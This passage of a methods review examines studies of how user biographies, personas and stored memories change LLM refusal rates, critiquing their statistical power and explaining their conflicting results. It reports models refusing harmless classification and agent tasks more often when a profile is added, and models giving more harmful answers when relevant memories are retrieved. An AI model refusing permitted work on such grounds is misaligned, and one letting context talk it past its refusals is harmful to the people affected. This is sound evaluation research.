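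The two sets did not differ significantly on political requests, but this result is too weak to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that only identity affects those refusals. If the check used as many biographies and responses as the main comparisons, it would have missed a difference of up to about 5 points nearly as often as the main analysis would, and the gender gap on right-leaning requests was 4.5 points. The check does support the political result, because a 32-point difference between the sets would have been obvious.

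The size of the political gap also depends on how Li and colleagues chose their requests. They kept only those that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 test users. If these requests made up a fifth of all political requests and the user's politics had no effect on the rest, the gap across all political requests would be about 6 points.

### Random personas and repeated texts

*No for Some, Yes for Others* has many more prompts, but its personas are kinds of people named inside the question, not profiles of the user. For example, a prompt might ask whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive. The study tested 15 personas, covering gender, race, religion and disability, on 16 models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness.

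The researchers tested each text with ten randomly chosen combinations of persona and prompt template, out of the 135 possible with 15 personas and nine templates. This produced 30,000 prompts for the logic task, 50,000 for politeness and 47,010 for offensiveness. Every model received all of them at temperature zero.

With random assignment, the texts paired with one persona are, on average, no more sensitive than those paired with another, so a difference between personas can be attributed to the words that name them. For one model on the offensiveness task, each persona has about 3,100 responses. At the average refusal rate of 14.7%, the minimum detectable difference between two personas is 2.5 percentage points, or 3.9 after a Bonferroni correction for all 105 pairs.

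Using each text ten times hardly affects this comparison, because a text's general tendency to provoke refusals mostly cancels out. Any effect that a text has only with a particular persona remains. On average, a response shares both its text and its persona with 9/15 = 0.6 other responses from the same model, so the design effect is 1 + 0.6r, where r is the intraclass correlation of these persona-specific effects. Since r is at most 1, the design effect is at most 1.6.

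Comparisons of tasks lose more precision, because all ten versions of a text belong to the same task. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 50,000 politeness prompts provide about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. Every model received the same prompts, so comparisons of models can pair the responses and gain precision.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* fits a single logistic regression to its pooled data, with terms for persona, task, template and model. The paper mentions no correction for repeated texts, although each text appears 160 times. The regression also has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a persona multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor in every model and task.

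The paper's results contradict that assumption. For a Black person, the refusal rate averaged 48% in the Llama models that refused most and 9% in the Gemma 2 models. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender people. A coefficient for "Black" is therefore an average over these 16 models and may not predict what another model would do. Averaged over models, refusal rates were 14.7% for a Black person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person, a gap of about 10 points. If this gap had a standard deviation of 15 points between models, a study with 16 models could reliably detect only an average gap of at least 11 points in models of this kind.

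The paper ranks the choice of model as the most important influence, followed by task, persona and template. This ranking depends on what the researchers included. Two Llama 2 models produced 70% of all refusals on the offensiveness task, so leaving them out would make the choice of model look less important. The effect of "task" combines the instruction with the texts, because each task used different texts. The regression also doesn't clearly support ranking templates last. Asking for only a label lowered the log-odds of refusal by 1.5 to 2.0 relative to the reference template. This was a bigger shift than for any persona except Black and White, whose coefficients were measured relative to an atheist persona.

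### Adding any profile at all

A study may have too little power to distinguish two profiles but enough to show that having a profile affects refusals. In Yildirim's study, 48 tests compared a biography, with or without the disclosure, with no biography. After correction, 14 were significant, all with more refusals when there was a biography. On harmless tasks, the plain biography raised refusals by 8.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5. On harmful tasks, it raised them by 9.1 points for DeepSeek 3.2.

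Each correction covered eight tests rather than all 48, so a few of the 14 significant results may be false positives, though such consistent increases are unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison also uses only one biography. The biography came with an introduction and the line "Here is what I want you to do:", so the unusual format, rather than information about the user, may have caused the extra refusals.

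A change of wording also complicates the comparison in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. On the offensiveness task, naming a persona raised refusals by 12 to 17 points in four of the 16 models. With 47,010 prompts, these increases are far too large to be chance. But the version without a persona asked for the model's own classification of the text, while the version with one asked what a member of some group would say. A model may refuse to speak for a group without being more cautious toward users who belong to it.

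Li and colleagues got different results depending on how they counted refusals. GPT-3.5 gave more refusals containing stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" when it had no user biography. But when GPT-4o labelled the responses and counted changes of subject as refusals too, GPT-3.5 refused no more often without a biography than with one. GPT-3.5 apparently became more conversational with a biography and refused more gently, so a search for stock phrases would have made the biographies appear to reduce refusals.

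Guo and colleagues found the opposite of what Yildirim found. They took the conversation histories of ten fictional users from an existing data set and stored them in five memory systems, which are programs that save facts about a user and retrieve them later. For each of 750 harmful queries, the system retrieved three memories and placed them in the model's context. A classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not. The comparison condition used the same prompt template without memories, so the template can't explain the result.

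They report that memories increased harmful answers by between 15.8% and 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest increase was from 23.1% to 26.8% (3.7 percentage points), for GPT-4o-mini, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9% (21.9 points), for DeepSeek-V3.2. The average rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations of five models and five memory systems.

Guo and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests for these results. If we use the variances from the earlier illustration, with 0.05 for the randomness of responses in each condition, and treat the 750 queries as independent, the standard error for these ten users is roughly 1.0 point and the minimum detectable difference is roughly 2.8 points. If the average effect of memories varies between users with a standard deviation of 4 points, the minimum detectable average effect across users of this kind is about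 5 points.

The increases of 3.7 to 6.5 points for GPT-4o-mini are therefore only moderately convincing evidence about other users. The increases of 12 to 22 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 are much stronger evidence. The 25 increases are not independent, however, because each model's five memory systems were compared with the same baseline. The baseline rates are whole percentages of the queries in each category, which suggests that each query had only one response without memories. If a model's baseline was low by chance, all five of its increases would be too large by a point or two, but not by 12.

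### Why do the studies disagree about the direction?

Low power can explain some of the disagreement within Yildirim's study. The mental-health sentence raised refusals of harmful tasks by 6.2 points for GPT 5.2 and lowered them by 2.8 points for GPT 5-mini. These changes differ by 9.1 points, with a standard error of about 5.9, so they may both be noisy estimates of the same small effect.

Chance is a less likely explanation on the jailbreak tasks, where the sentence raised refusals by 8.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered them by 9.1 points for GPT 5-mini. These changes differ by 17.1 points, with a standard error of about 4.8 points if the tasks are independent, so the p-value is about 0.0004. Multiplying it by the 28 possible pairs of models gives about 0.01. The sentence may well have opposite effects on these two models, even though neither change was significant on its own after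 correction.

Yildirim reached the opposite conclusion to Guo and colleagues. Low power cannot explain this, and neither can a difference between models, because both studies tested DeepSeek 3.2. In Yildirim's study, the plain biography lowered the model's average harm score on harmful tasks from 38.9% to 32.1%. The 95% interval for the fall was 2.4 to 11.3 points. In the study by Guo and colleagues, memories more than doubled the model's rate of harmful answers with every memory system.

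One likely reason is that the profiles differ in how closely they relate to the request. Yildirim's project coordinator biography is unrelated to the tasks, so it gives the model no innocent explanation for them. The memory systems look for memories relevant to each query. Guo and colleagues describe a user whose history of hiking led the model to treat a dangerous question as one about campfires. They also added conversations on a single theme, such as financial stress, to some users' histories. With GPT-4o and one of the memory systems, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme. Li and colleagues likewise found that a user's political views mattered for political requests but had no significant effect on requests for censored information.

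The requests also differ in how clearly harmful they are. AgentHarm's harmful tasks are openly malicious, whereas the 750 queries include ambiguous ones such as "Should I sell sex?", whose interpretation can change more with a detail about the user. *No for Some, Yes for Others* used harmless classification tasks. Refusal rates on these were near zero in most models, so any effect would almost certainly have to be an increase.

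Refusal rates and task scores can also change by different amounts within one study. For GPT 5.2, the biography with the disclosure raised refusals of harmful tasks by 10.2 points compared with no biography, but the harm score fell by only 1.4 points. An agent already failing at a task can start refusing it without much change in its score. On harmless tasks, the score fell by 10.4 points while refusals rose by a nonsignificant 4.5 points. A rise in harmful answers, as in Guo and colleagues' study, therefore doesn't have to mean an equal fall in refusals, because a model may previously have given vague or incomplete answers that counted as neither.

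The published data cannot separate these explanations because the profiles, requests and outcomes all differed between studies. A single experiment could separate them by sending both sets of requests under three conditions (no profile, an unrelated biography, or relevant memories) and scoring every response for both refusal and harm. If relevance is the main reason, the memories would increase harmful answers to both sets of requests, but the unrelated biography would not.
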